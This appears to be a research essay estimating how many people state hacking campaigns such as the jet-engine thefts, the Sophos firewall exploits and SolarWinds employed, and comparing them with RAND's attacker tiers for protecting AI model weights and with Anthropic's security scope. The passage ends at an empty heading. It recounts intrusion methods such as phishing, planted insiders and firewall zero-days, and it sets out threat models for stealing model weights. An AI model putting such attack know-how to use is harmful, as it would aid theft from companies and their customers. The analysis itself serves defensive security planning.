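A routine inbox very likely took far less than 3 person-years of work. The price covers sales staff, entertainment, servers, profit and failed attempts as well as hands-on work, and it depends on how badly the customer wants the contents and what competitors charge. i-Soon might open an important official's inbox in an afternoon with a stolen password and still sell it for $50,000.

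The price loosely limits how much labour a contractor can routinely spend on a target. A company that regularly spent $100,000 on labour to get inboxes that sold for $50,000 would go out of business. It might still take such a loss occasionally, to win a customer or because it expected to sell the same data twice. A ministry can lose money on a target indefinitely, so we can infer little from this limit about the state's own teams.

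Prices per inbox are also hard to turn into a figure for a whole company. Stealing ten employees' inboxes may take ten separate break-ins, or a single break-in to the server that holds them all. If one break-in was enough, multiplying the price by ten would count the same work ten times. A contract for a whole dataset has a similar problem, because the hackers may have stolen the data months earlier while looking for something else.

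### Operator-years per target

The table below gives rough estimates of hands-on work in the four cases. The floors and ceilings are not strict limits, because they depend on the assumptions in the last column.

| Target | Floor (operator-years) | Plausible ceiling (operator-years) | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equifax, 2017 | 0.25 | 2 | Floor: the four accused spent a quarter of their time on it for three months. Ceiling: they worked full time, as did four colleagues whom nobody has named |
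| Boeing's C-17, from 2009 | 0.25 | 4 | Floor: one operator spent a quarter of his time on it for a year. Ceiling: two operators spent half their time on it for four years |
| APT1, average victim | 0.25 | 3 | Floor: 50 operators, and Mandiant knew of a tenth of the victims. Ceiling: 300 operators, and it knew of a fifth |
| APT1, favoured victim | 2.5 | 15 | Between 50 and 300 operators, 705 victims, and a tenth of the victims took half the work |
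| i-Soon, one inbox | Close to 0 | 3 | Floor: a stolen password already worked. Ceiling: all of a $75,000 price paid for labour at $25,000 a year |

The number of defendants is only a minimum for the number of people involved. An indictment will probably omit an operator who never used a traceable account or who was moved to another job after a month. Prosecutors are also less likely to identify a translator or malware author who never connected to the victim's network. The indictment over stolen jet-engine designs is unusual because it charges intelligence officers and company insiders as well as hackers.

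But the minimum number of people who worked on a target is not necessarily the minimum number of operator-years. The Equifax row starts at 0.25 operator-years instead of 1 because the charges do not show that any of the four officers worked on the hack full time.

The visible hands-on effort against a single valuable company therefore often comes to a few operator-years or less. This fits the estimates for NXP, where even a generous guess came to about one operator-year. The Equifax and C-17 thefts, which both involved few identified people and major losses, are reasonably good evidence that hackers can steal a great deal without a large team.

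The four cases are much weaker evidence about the most effort a state would put into one company. All four involve Chinese hacking, and investigators learned about them because someone made a mistake, kept incriminating emails or leaked a company's files. The estimates for Equifax and the C-17 each cover one known group and leave out most of the support effort. The row for APT1's favoured victims also shows that one large group could put 15 operator-years into a company without the group's average looking unusual. No public source identifies which of APT1's victims, if any, received that much.

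## The largest documented efforts

In the largest campaigns on public record, much of the work happened outside the victim's network. Intelligence officers took employees of an engine maker to dinner, and researchers in one Chinese city looked for flaws in one brand of firewall. Public records describe this supporting work in unusual detail for two Chinese campaigns, and a few operations by other states allow a rough comparison.

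### Jet engines, 2010 to 2015

In late 2009 the Chinese state-owned aircraft maker Comac chose an engine for its new airliner, the C919, from CFM, a joint venture between the American company GE and the French company Safran. A month later, hackers broke into Capstone Turbine, a gas turbine manufacturer in Los Angeles. Computer Weekly's *Researchers reveal the cyber campaign that built China's new airliner* reports that CrowdStrike believes state-owned companies identified the technology they lacked, and that the intelligence services were then probably told to get it. CrowdStrike infers this from the timing and from American court papers. The inference is plausible, but nobody has published an order assigning the task.

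In October 2018 the U.S. Department of Justice's indictment *United States of America v. Zhang Zhang-Gui* (2018) charged ten people. Two were officers in the Jiangsu provincial bureau of China's Ministry of State Security, in Nanjing.

| Person | Alleged role |
|---|---|
| Zha Rong | Division director at the bureau; oversaw the intrusion at the French engine maker |
| Chai Meng | Section chief; coordinated the hackers and the insiders there |
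| Liu Chunliang | Lead hacker; directed others, and set up and paid for servers and web addresses |
| Zhang Zhang-Gui | Hacker; tested phishing emails and maintained infrastructure |
| Gao Hong Kun | Hacker under Liu; worked on Capstone and an Arizona parts maker |
| Zhuang Xiaowei | Hacker and malware developer under Liu; stole data from an Oregon parts maker |
| Ma Zhiqi | Hacker under Liu; received a login and instructions for the Arizona company |
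| Gu Gen | Insider; head of IT and security at the French company's office in Suzhou |
| Tian Xi | Insider; product manager in the same office |
| Li Xiao | Friend of Zhang; charged only over hacking the two allegedly did for their own benefit |

The indictment also mentions an unnamed intelligence officer who handled the two insiders, and an uncharged associate of Liu who hacked or wrote malware. Excluding Li, that makes eleven people working for the state, at most six of them operators. *Building China's Comac C919 airplane involved a lot of hacking, report says* credits the security researcher Yu Pingan with writing Sakula, the malware the group used most. He could be the uncharged associate, so the total may still be eleven.

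#### From one company to the next

The indictment names or describes 13 hacked companies. It links only four to the engine: the French manufacturer and three parts makers in Massachusetts, Arizona and Oregon. Six others made aircraft equipment or turbines. The last three were a technology company in San Diego, a critical infrastructure company and an Australian registrar, which manages web addresses for other businesses.

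The hackers often used one company to attack another. In January 2010, they created an account on Capstone's email server and sent Zhang a test phishing message from it. In 2012, they put malware on Capstone's website to infect its visitors. They also prepared a phishing email that used the address "capstonetrubine.com", with two letters swapped.

The hackers entered the Arizona company through a phishing email in May 2012. In December, Liu gave Ma a login for one of the company's servers and explained how to package the data without attracting attention. Someone followed those instructions 67 days later. The group may have been busy with other companies, since a team working only on this one is unlikely to have waited so long.

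In August 2013, Liu sent Ma an article about how the Syrian Electronic Army, a group of hackers who supported the Syrian government, had broken into the Australian registrar. In December, Liu and Ma's group used the same method to break into the registrar and hijack the San Diego company's web addresses. Over the next six weeks, they got into about 40 of the company's computers.

Zhang had meanwhile given some of the group's malware to his friend Li, who used it on the same San Diego company. An investigator who sorted activity by malware would probably have counted Li as part of the state's team. But Li's hours don't belong in the total, because nobody at the bureau appears to have assigned him the work.

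#### The insiders

The French manufacturer was Safran, according to CrowdStrike's account in Roll Call's *Underground hackers and spies helped China steal jet secrets* (2019). The unnamed officer met Tian at a restaurant in Suzhou in mid-November 2013. Later that month, the officer arranged to bring Tian malware and suggested that he take his French colleagues to dinner so that the officer could pretend to run into them. In December, the officer asked Tian three times whether he had installed the malware. On 25 January 2014, Tian installed the Sakula malware on a company laptop from a USB drive and texted, "The horse was planted this morning."

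In February an infected Safran computer contacted one of the group's addresses, and American authorities alerted the French. Safran asked Gu, the security manager in Suzhou, to look into it, and he warned the bureau. The officer asked Chai whether the address was theirs, and within hours someone had deleted it.

The indictment shows the bureau using both hacking and insiders at once in January 2014, although CrowdStrike says it recruited insiders only in the rare cases where hacking failed. When Gu told the officer that Safran was warning staff about a fake email, the officer had to ask Chai whether his people had sent it, and they had. Two parts of one provincial bureau, working on the same company, therefore did not always know what the other was doing. If intruders inside a company seem uncoordinated, that is only weak evidence that they have different employers.

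If the three officers spent half their time on Safran from mid-November to the end of February, and two hackers spent a quarter of theirs, the officers' work comes to about 0.4 person-years and the hackers' to about 0.15 operator-years. These shares are guesses, but the officers would still have done more work than the hackers with only a fifth of their time on Safran.

In September 2014 the hackers also used a page on one of Safran's web domains to infect the Oregon company. Zhuang stole data from the company until May 2015, when it found and removed the malware, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Intelligence Officers and Their Recruited Hackers and Insiders Conspired to Steal*.

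#### How much work it was

If all six possible operators had worked full time from January 2010 to May 2015, the campaign would have taken about 32 operator-years. That is very unlikely, because the indictment describes one break-in in 2010, some registration of web addresses in 2011, and nothing more until May 2012. The group may have been busier than the charges show. If three hackers spent a quarter of their time on it for the last three years, the total would be about 2 operator-years.

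Divided evenly among 13 companies, the effort comes to roughly 0.2 to 2.5 operator-years each, about the same as for Equifax or the C-17. The combined effort aimed at one engine was larger. A manufacturer that counts only intrusions into its own network will miss the effort hackers spent on its suppliers because of their work for it.

The Jiangsu bureau also went after GE's half of the partnership. Xu Yanjun was a deputy division director there, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Jury Convicts Chinese Intelligence Officer of Espionage Crimes*. In 2017 he invited a GE Aviation employee to speak at a university in China to try to obtain the design of the company's composite fan module, which no other company had managed to copy. According to the department's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*, Xu and others paid experts a stipend and travel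 costs for such visits. Some ministry staff then took the guests to dinner while others copied the computers left in their hotel rooms.

This case is better tested than the other, because a jury heard the evidence. The U.S. Department of Justice later announced that an appeals court had upheld the conviction and the 20-year sentence. The appeals court's opinion, *United States v. Xu* (Davis, 2024), describes a conspiracy that covered several aviation companies over five years, so not all of Xu's time can count towards GE. His attempt on the fan module also failed.

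### Sophos, 2018 to 2023

Sophos, the British security firm that investigated Crimson Palace, has also been a target. Several Chinese groups spent at least five years attacking its firewalls, the devices that stand between a company's network and the internet. Sophos' *Pacific Rim timeline* (2024) begins in December 2018 at the Indian offices of Cyberoam, a Sophos subsidiary, where a computer that ran a wall display had started scanning the network. Investigators found a complex rootkit, malware that hides deep inside a system. Sophos now thinks the intruders wanted information to help them attack network devices.

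The attacks on customers' firewalls came in several waves:

- In April 2020 hackers used a zero-day to install malware that Sophos named Asnarök. Sophos began repairing the firewalls the day after it received the first report, and Dutch police seized the main control server.
- In June 2020, 56 days after the first attack began, hackers used a second zero-day. This time they planted a small script that waited for commands, so there was no central server to seize.
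- In November 2020 hackers used another zero-day on Cyberoam's older devices. The French cybersecurity agency linked this attack to the Chinese group APT31, which was using the devices as relays to hide attacks on others.
- In 2022 hackers used two more zero-days against selected organisations, mostly in Asia, including government departments and a Tibetan group. They typed commands by hand and adapted their tools to each victim.
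- In late 2023 hackers found a way around one of Sophos's fixes. Sophos has high confidence that this was a different group, because it used other tools and chose governments mostly outside the usual region.

#### The researchers in Chengdu

Sophos could see some of this work before hackers used it in attacks. The exploit developers tested on Sophos firewalls, which sent technical data back to the company just as other customers' firewalls did. Developers had been testing parts of the Asnarök attack on one device in Chengdu, the capital of Sichuan province, since February 2020. Sophos then secretly installed monitoring software on some of the developers' test machines. In July 2020 the software revealed a new exploit in development, which hackers had already used against a law firm and an IT services company.

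Sophos linked one set of devices, with medium confidence, to a research institute of Sichuan Silence, a company in Sichuan. In December 2024 American prosecutors charged Guan Tianfeng, an employee of the company. The U.S. Department of Justice's *China-Based Hacker Charged for Conspiring to Develop and Deploy Malware* alleges that he found the April 2020 flaw, and that he and colleagues at the company infected about 81,000 firewalls. It says the company had worked for China's police ministry, among others. Axios' *U.S. sanctions, charges Chinese hacker for infecting firewalls* (2024) describes the company's main clients as intelligence agencies.

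Another set of devices belonged to someone Sophos calls TStark. A former researcher at a Chengdu university had previously registered one of them. In its overview of the investigation, Sophos says with high confidence that developers in Sichuan produced exploits that several state groups then used. It has medium confidence that a wider community around Chengdu's universities existed and reported flaws both to manufacturers and to people working for the state. Sophos twice received a helpful report of a flaw at a suspicious moment. In March 2022 it paid $20,000 for details of a flaw that hackers were already exploiting.

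None of these sources gives the number of researchers. The timeline describes seven new ways into the firewalls, including the late 2023 bypass. If each took one person-year to find and turn into a working attack, that is seven person-years. Three customised rootkits and an experimental program for infecting a firewall's firmware might add another two, at six months each. Nine person-years over five years is an average of about two people working full-time. If everything took three times as long, the average would be five or six people. A small company could field a team of that size, although the estimate excludes failed research and all the work of hacking customers.

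#### Whether better hackers replaced the first ones

Sophos (2024) says in a press release that after it repelled the initial attacks, the adversaries "brought in more experienced operators". If true, this would be one of the few public examples of a state responding to a good defence by assigning better people. Sophos gives no names or numbers for this claim, so we have to judge it from the attacks.

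The developers apparently prepared the June 2020 attack in parallel with Asnarök, rather than as a quick response to its failure, and used it when Asnarök stopped working. A device that probably belonged to the attackers was already running a version of the new script on 9 April, before Asnarök began.

Later changes are better evidence. After Sophos used data collection on the developers' own test devices to watch them, the developers found and blocked it, and they left fewer traces online. The attacks also became more careful and more selective, though Sophos dates this shift to 2021 in its timeline and to mid-2022 in its overview. Some of the people involved were clearly learning, but the exploits were passing to several groups, so the skilled operators of 2022 may have been newcomers with their own assignments rather than reinforcements for the people who failed in 2020.

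### Sharing out the cost of a tool

The choice of accounting rule matters a great deal when one exploit is used on 81,000 firewalls. The table assumes that the April 2020 attack took one person-year, or 1,760 working hours, to develop, and shows how much of that counts towards one organisation with one infected firewall. The third row also assumes that the hackers wanted to reach only 50 organisations.

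| Rule | Share of the development work |
|---|---|
| Charge every victim the whole cost | 1 person-year |
| Divide it evenly among all infected firewalls | About 1.3 minutes |
| Divide it among the 50 organisations the hackers wanted | 4.4 days for each of the 50, nothing for the rest |
| Charge only work done because of this victim | Nothing, unless someone built or adapted the attack for it |

Attributing the full effort to every victim reflects the danger to each one, but the figures cannot be added together, because they would total 81,000 person-years for a job that took one. Dividing the effort evenly among the victims avoids this problem and suits someone estimating a state's total budget.

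An even split can also give strange results. Sophos found only two victims of the July 2020 exploit, so each would account for half the effort. If that exploit also took one person-year, the law firm's share would be 110 working days, compared with 1.3 minutes for a victim of the April attack. Yet the law firm was probably no more important to the hackers. Its share is larger because Sophos caught the exploit before they could use it widely.

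The last rule best measures how much effort a company draws, because it counts only the work the state would not have done if that company had not existed. It is also the hardest to apply, since it depends on the developers' reasons. All of the estimated 9 person-years should fairly clearly count towards Sophos, since people studied the inner workings of its firewalls only because Sophos made them. The same work should count towards one of its customers only if the state wanted to hack that customer badly enough to order an exploit for that purpose.

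### Secrets, or a way to someone else

Sophos drew this effort mainly because of where its products were installed. The hackers are known to have broken into its own offices only once, and they spent the following years attacking its customers' devices. This made Sophos a gateway, a company that hackers target to reach others. The Australian registrar was purely a gateway and Hewlett-Packard was largely one, but hackers targeted Safran, at least at first, for its own secrets.

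The difference affects how long an effort is likely to last. Hackers who want one set of designs can leave once they have them. A gateway stays useful as long as it has customers who interest the hackers, and each new customer is another reason to keep access. Effort against a gateway is also weaker evidence about the company itself, because a competitor with the same customers might have served the hackers just as well.

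In March 2014 The New York Times and Der Spiegel described an American operation against Huawei called Shotgiant, using documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA). The agency had broken into servers at Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen, read executives' email and copied the source code of some products. It wanted to learn whether Huawei had ties to the Chinese army and how to exploit Huawei equipment in the countries that bought it. One document includes a complaint that the agency had more data than it knew what to do with, which suggests that it was limited more by its number of analysts than by its access. The newspapers did not report how many people worked on the operation.

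Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, hacked the Belgian telecom operator Belgacom, according to other documents from Snowden. Belgacom's international subsidiary carried roaming traffic for mobile phone companies in many countries. The Intercept reported in 2014 that GCHQ broke in by stages in 2010 and 2011. GCHQ first identified engineers with useful access, then infected their computers by sending them to fake copies of websites such as LinkedIn. Belgacom did not find the malware until 2013. GCHQ studied those engineers specifically to get into Belgacom, but the traffic it wanted belonged mostly to other companies' customers.

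#### Kaspersky

Kaspersky, a Russian security firm, is a clearer example of a company targeted for its own secrets. In June 2015 it announced that hackers had been in its network for months, using malware it called Duqu 2.0 and up to three zero-days. It said they were looking for information about its technology and its investigations into other hackers. The New York Times later reported that Israeli intelligence was behind the intrusion.

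Eugene Kaspersky, the firm's founder, called the cost of developing and maintaining the Duqu 2.0 malware colossal. Converting that cost into labour requires a dollar figure, and the choice of figure affects the result more than anything else in the calculation. At $100,000 per person-year, $10 million would pay for 100 person-years and $50 million for 500. A hacked security firm also has a reason to describe the attack as exceptionally expensive. The hackers used Duqu 2.0 against other targets too, including venues for the international talks on Iran's nuclear programme, so splitting the cost evenly among targets would assign only part of it to the firm.

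Kaspersky announced another intrusion in June 2023. Someone had infected dozens of its employees' iPhones through invisible messages that required no action from the user. The firm called this Operation Triangulation and found traces going back to 2019. The attack combined four zero-days, one of which relied on a hardware feature that Apple had never publicly documented.

Four zero-days in one attack imply a lot of skilled research, but that research may not have been done to target Kaspersky. The same attack could work on many other people's iPhones. Russia's security service said that thousands of phones had been infected, including diplomats', and accused the NSA. Kaspersky named no state. If the security service's count is roughly right, Kaspersky's employees may have been a small part of a much larger operation. Targeting them was also risky, since people who analyse malware for a living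 were more likely than most to find the exploits and make them useless.

### SolarWinds and the thousand engineers

The largest public estimate of the number of people behind one operation is for the SolarWinds hack of 2020, which the American government attributes to Russia's foreign intelligence service. SolarWinds, an American company, makes software for managing networks. The hackers were in its systems by September 2019, and the following spring they put a back door into an update that up to 18,000 customers installed. The White House said in February 2021 that the hackers had then compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

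That month Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the American television programme 60 Minutes that more than 1,000 engineers had probably worked on the attacks. He told a Senate committee much the same, explaining that Microsoft had estimated how many engineers all the work it could see would have taken. Mandiant had similarly inferred the size of APT1 from the group's servers. Microsoft mentioned no staff list or intercepted messages to check its estimate against.

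Microsoft's estimate of 1,000 engineers is doubtful. The company did not publish its calculation or say whether the total included people who had built tools years earlier for other operations. It also had a reason to overstate the number, because the hackers had got into its own network and looked at some of its source code, and a larger team of attackers made that breach less embarrassing. The back door was only about 4,000 lines of code, but writing it was a small part of the job. The hackers also had to understand how SolarWinds built its software, and then stay hidden in each customer's network.

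A rough calculation gives a smaller team. Suppose that 20 people worked on SolarWinds and the back door for the 15 months from September 2019 until the discovery in December 2020. Add half an operator-year for each of 110 customers, and two people in support for every operator:

20 people × 1.25 years = 25 person-years

110 customers × 0.5 operator-years = 55 operator-years

55 operator-years × 2 = 110 person-years of support

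The total is 190 person-years, or about 150 people working full time for 15 months. With 1,000 full-time people, the same operation would have used more than six times as much labour. That is possible if the hackers spent far longer on each customer, but no public evidence shows that they did.

The number 1,000, which RAND also uses for its most capable attackers, is an even poorer measure of the effort spent on SolarWinds alone. Under the assumptions above, the attackers spent 25 person-years on SolarWinds and 165 on its customers. Smith also counted people without saying how long they worked. On this operation, 1,000 engineers working for one month each would have contributed about 83 person-years, less than half the total for the hypothetical team of 150.

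## The attacker sizes that AI security standards assume

The figure of 1,000 people also appears in the scale most often used to rate the security of AI companies, which comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by RAND (2024), an American research organisation. Model weights are the learned numbers in a trained AI model, and anyone who steals a copy can run the model without the developer's restrictions. To work out which defences would keep the weights from which attackers, RAND first had to define how big an attacker can be.

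### The five tiers

RAND sorts hacking operations into five tiers of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5.

| Tier | People | Time | Budget, up to | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | 1 | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure or access |
| OC2, professional opportunists | 1 | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | 10 | Several months | $1 million | Major infrastructure but no access to the company; insiders have access but far fewer resources |
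| OC4, standard operations by leading state hackers | 100 | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

OC4 and OC5 include people who recruit informants or carry out physical operations, as well as hackers. The people in OC5 have expertise years ahead of anything public. RAND says the top states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of operations reach OC5.

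Each row describes an upper limit on capability. An operation belongs in OC4 if it is "roughly less capable than or comparable to" 100 such people working for a year. A team of 20 with excellent tools could therefore fit OC4, so a tier does not show how many people an operation employs.

RAND interviewed 32 experts for the report: 14 who worked at frontier AI developers (the few companies that train the most capable models), six national security officials, six people from the security industry, four independent AI experts with experience at frontier developers, and two specialists in insider threats. RAND says it developed the tiers in consultation with experts, and its description of that step doesn't mention counting real hacking teams. The round numbers also suggest that the tiers are convenient thresholds. RAND calls them a simplification and describes them as points along a continuum.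 They are meant to give AI companies and governments a common vocabulary.

The experts agreed much less about what OC4 and OC5 attackers can do than about what OC1 to OC3 attackers can do. OC4 and OC5 matter most when assessing the threat from states.

### From attackers to defences

Each tier has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5. A company at SL3 can probably stop an OC3 operation, and one at SL4 can probably stop most OC4 operations. RAND defines SL5 more cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations.

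To decide which defences belong at which level, RAND listed 38 ways to attack a company, from guessing passwords to bribing staff. Experts helped score how feasible each attack was for each tier of attacker, from 1 to 5. RAND generally put each defence in the lowest level whose matching attacker scored above 1 for the attack that the defence was meant to stop. At SL3, for example, staff can use the weights only through software that makes them hard to copy. SL4 adds isolated storage and a hardware-enforced limit on how fast data can leave it.

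Because of the output limit, an attacker's patience matters as well as its size. If a model's weights take up two terabytes and data can leave at one megabyte per second, an intruder who could use the whole allowance unnoticed would need 23 days to steal them. The hackers who broke into NXP stayed for more than two years. At ten kilobytes per second, the theft would take over six years, longer than almost any intrusion on record.

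RAND scored the chance that a single operation succeeds, and noted that the chance that at least one succeeds is higher if many try. This matters when several groups target one company. If a company stops nine in ten OC4 operations and faces five independent ones, there is a 41% chance that at least one gets through.

### The same tiers for ideas

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the scale to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI models better or cheaper to build. It defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, and matches them to the same five attackers. It reprints the 2024 definitions unchanged, so it does not provide a second estimate of how large state operations are.

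The attacker's size matters less for stealing insights than for stealing weights. Weights are a huge file that a company can keep in a few places, but an engineer can reveal a valuable training method in conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to obtain insights, six of them new, including getting employees to talk and learning from people who have left. Their 20 experts were most worried about human intelligence, meaning information obtained from people. They rated several methods, such as exploiting exposed passwords or former employees, as feasible even for OC1.

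A company can aim for different security levels for different assets, such as the fourth level for its weights and the second for its insights if it thinks the weights are more likely to be a target. But the jet-engine campaign, in which officers cultivated employees at Safran while hackers attacked its network, suggests that a state would not necessarily follow that division. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that ISL4 and ISL5 could require isolated facilities, intensive vetting and limits on travel, some of which may need government help and years of preparation.

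### How the tiers compare with known operations

To compare the tiers with real cases, we need to convert them into operator-years. Earlier estimates assumed two people in support for every operator, so suppose that a third of the people in each tier do the hacking, and that "years" means three:

OC4: 100 people × 1 year ÷ 3 = about 33 operator-years

OC5: 1,000 people × 3 years ÷ 3 = 1,000 operator-years

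The highest estimate for one company in the public cases was 15 operator-years, for a favoured victim of APT1. OC4 is about twice that, and OC5 is about 67 times that. The gap is much larger for the thefts with named suspects, where even generous upper estimates were 2 operator-years for Equifax and 4 for Boeing's C-17.

The ratios depend heavily on the assumptions. If only one person in ten were an operator, OC4 would come to 10 operator-years, less than the highest APT1 estimate. OC5 would still come to 300, or 500 if "years" meant five instead of three. No reasonable choice of assumptions brings OC5 close to any known operation against one company.

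SolarWinds comes closest to OC5, but only if we count the effort spent on its customers too. The rough estimate for the whole campaign was 190 person-years, more than OC4's 100 but only 6% of OC5's 3,000. Even if 1,000 engineers had worked on it full time for 15 months, the total would have been 1,250 person-years, less than half of OC5's.

The C-17 hackers claimed to have spent about $393,000, which is also within the limit for OC3. RAND's limits on money and people match better in some countries than in others. At $25,000 a year per hacker, the figure assumed earlier for i-Soon, OC4's $10 million would pay for 400 person-years, four times the labour RAND states for that level. A shortage of skilled people would therefore probably limit a Chinese service more than a shortage of money.

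Duration is the exception, because some intrusions have lasted much longer than the year that RAND allows for OC4. APT1 kept its access to one victim for almost five years, and Weaver Ant stayed in one telecom operator for more than four, though the hackers were probably working on each victim for only a small part of that time.

Several of the best-known state thefts would fit in OC3, the tier of crime syndicates, if judged by the number of people and the cost. Their resources make them look more like OC4, since the hackers had a government's protection and could draw on its infrastructure. A company that can stop ten good criminals therefore may not be able to stop four army officers with that support.

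### Why no known operation is that large

One explanation for the gap is that OC5 is a planning ceiling and no state has yet put that much into one company. RAND's wording allows this, because the tier covers operations up to that size and RAND says that even the most advanced states rarely mount them. A security team can reasonably prepare for a larger attack than it expects.

It is also hard to see what 1,000 people would do. A few operators can copy a company's most valuable files, as the C-17 case suggests, and each additional person inside a network leaves more traces. A state might need hundreds of people against a well-defended company if it had to find new flaws, compromise suppliers and recruit insiders at once. Few companies in the public cases were defended well enough to require this.

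RAND's evidence of scale mostly concerns total state budgets and workforces. It cites 231 cyber operations by American spy agencies in 2011, and at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in the US defence department's 2020 budget. It also cites testimony by the FBI's director implying that China had more than 175,000 hackers. He was speaking to a congressional committee that sets budgets, so he had a reason to choose a large number. These figures show that a major state could fund and staff an OC5 operation, but not that any state has directed that much effort at one target, let alone one company.

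The other explanation is that such operations exist and we don't know about them. The states that can mount them are also the best at hiding them, and many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Their testimony deserves some weight because they have access to secrets. But RAND doesn't say how many attacks the experts meant, how large those attacks were, or how many targeted companies.

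The lack of publicly known OC5 operations against companies is decent evidence against a large number of them, but weak evidence against a few. Suppose states had mounted ten over the past 20 years, and each had a 10% chance of becoming public in enough detail for outsiders to estimate its size. There would be a 35% chance that we had heard of none. With 50 operations, the chance would be only 0.5%.

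OC4 is a harder test of this explanation. At more than 100 operations a year, one top state would have run over 1,000 in a decade. If one in a hundred became public in enough detail, we should know of about ten. One likely reason we don't is that most standard state operations are far smaller than the tier's upper limit. However, reports on intrusions rarely reveal how many people were involved, so a large operation could be public without anyone recognising its size.

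Shared infrastructure narrows the gap in capability more than the gap in labour. RAND notes that a state that already has the tools and access can attack one more target for much less than it took to build them. Suppose a state had spent 20,000 person-years on them and used them against 500 targets. An even split would add 40 person-years to each target, so even a small operation like the Equifax theft would total at least 40. This is still far below OC5. But the state can use all of its tools and access against any one target, which might make a small team as capable as a very large one without them.

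RAND's definition of OC5 lists infrastructure built over decades separately from the 1,000 people and the $1 billion. A fair comparison that counts past work in the known cases would also have to count the decades of work behind OC5's infrastructure.

The first explanation is enough for most companies. A maker of gas turbines or a credit agency has little reason to plan for an attack by 1,000 people when the known thefts took so few. The lack of a public precedent for an attack that large is much less reassuring for a company that might be a state's top priority, because there have been few comparable targets.

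#### OC5 as a rank

In online discussions of AI security, people sometimes use OC5 to mean an attack among a state's top three priorities for the year. RAND's OC5 tier includes the handful of operations that the most capable states prioritise most, which partly supports this reading.

If OC5 refers to a state's top three operations each year, then OC5 attacks certainly happen, even if the largest operation employs only 200 people. A company then has to ask whether it is likely to be the target of one of them. If OC5 refers to operations of a certain size, the company has to ask whether anyone would spend up to $1 billion on attacking it. The first question is easier for an outsider to judge, but defenders learn much less from the answer about what they would have to stop.

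### Where Anthropic draws the line

AI companies have drawn a similar line between ordinary attackers and determined states. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons such as bioweapons. ASL-3's security measures were meant to protect model weights from non-state attackers, while a future ASL-4 standard would protect them from states. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced the first use of ASL-3, for Claude Opus 4.

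ASL-3's detailed scope was slightly wider than "non-state" suggests. It also covered state programmes that used broad, non-targeted techniques, but not those that specifically targeted Anthropic. Whether a state programme was in scope therefore depended on what its hackers were assigned to do, not how many there were. A state group of 300 hackers scanning the internet for unpatched servers would be in scope, while a state team of four assigned to Anthropic would not.

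The boundary is less clear in practice, because the policy described non-targeted techniques as those that did not involve novel attack chains. The hackers at NXP chose their target and kept coming back, but they got in with leaked and guessed passwords. ASL-3 would exclude such a team because of its purpose, though it arguably covers the methods they used.

ASL-3 also excluded some insiders. According to Anthropic (2026), version 2.2 amended a footnote to exclude both sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state. The previous version had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The change took effect in May 2025, the same month Anthropic began using ASL-3. RAND's OC3 includes insiders as senior as a member of the research team, so ASL-3 was probably narrower than SL3 in this respect. ASL-3 would now exclude an employee like Safran's product manager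 in Suzhou, who installed malware for an intelligence officer.

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and version 3.3 took effect in May. The new policy separates what Anthropic commits to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, partly because of RAND's view that companies cannot yet reliably protect weights against the most capable states without government help. Anthropic also introduced regular risk reports, which are now a better guide than the policy to what its security is supposed to stop.

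*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the report of the same name, describes that report's appendix on weight security. The ASL-3 protections are still aimed at cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. Sophisticated insiders, and states that use new chains of zero-days, remain out of scope. Anthropic says that neither it nor any other frontier developer meets the higher standard of protecting against these attackers. It lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights, but the public version redacts caveats on six of them.

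### The December 2026 ratings

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below SL3. The rating came from two people familiar with the matter, according to a Reuters summary in the Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah. Reuters could not verify the rating, and neither company immediately responded to its request for comment.

*OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (Gupta, 2026) quotes two former American officials by name. Brianna Rosen, who worked at the White House National Security Council and has studied the companies' security, said that OpenAI and Anthropic were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", well below what defending against China would require. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said that AI companies could do a lot more and should have to. RAND thanked her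 as one of the experts who contributed to its 2024 report, so she was already familiar with its approach.

Anthropic told the newspaper that it had invested heavily in protecting its weights, and that the problem needed continued cooperation between companies and governments. The main point is credible because Anthropic's own risk report had already said that the company could not reliably stop the most sophisticated states. The further claim that Anthropic might fall short of SL3 depends on the unnamed sources and Rosen, as does the rating for OpenAI.

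If the ratings are right, the two companies have roughly enough security, or slightly too little, to stop ten experienced criminals working for several months. Rosen said that much stronger security would require isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access, all of which could slow the development of new models.

The ratings are also less precise than they look. RAND says its lists of defences are not a complete standard or a compliance regime, so a company cannot pass or fail SL3 as it can an audit. Each level includes dozens of measures, and the published accounts do not show whether the companies lack one or many.

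## How concentrated effort could fall on a few AI developers

The publicly known attempts on AI developers appear smaller than the attacks SL3 is meant to stop, and some have no proven link to a state. Suspected state hackers have tried to break in, an employee has taken secrets, and rival companies have trained their own models on a developer's outputs, a practice called distillation. Only the state hackers' time counts as effort here. The other routes still matter because a state that can get what it wants through them has less reason to hack.

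### Hacking

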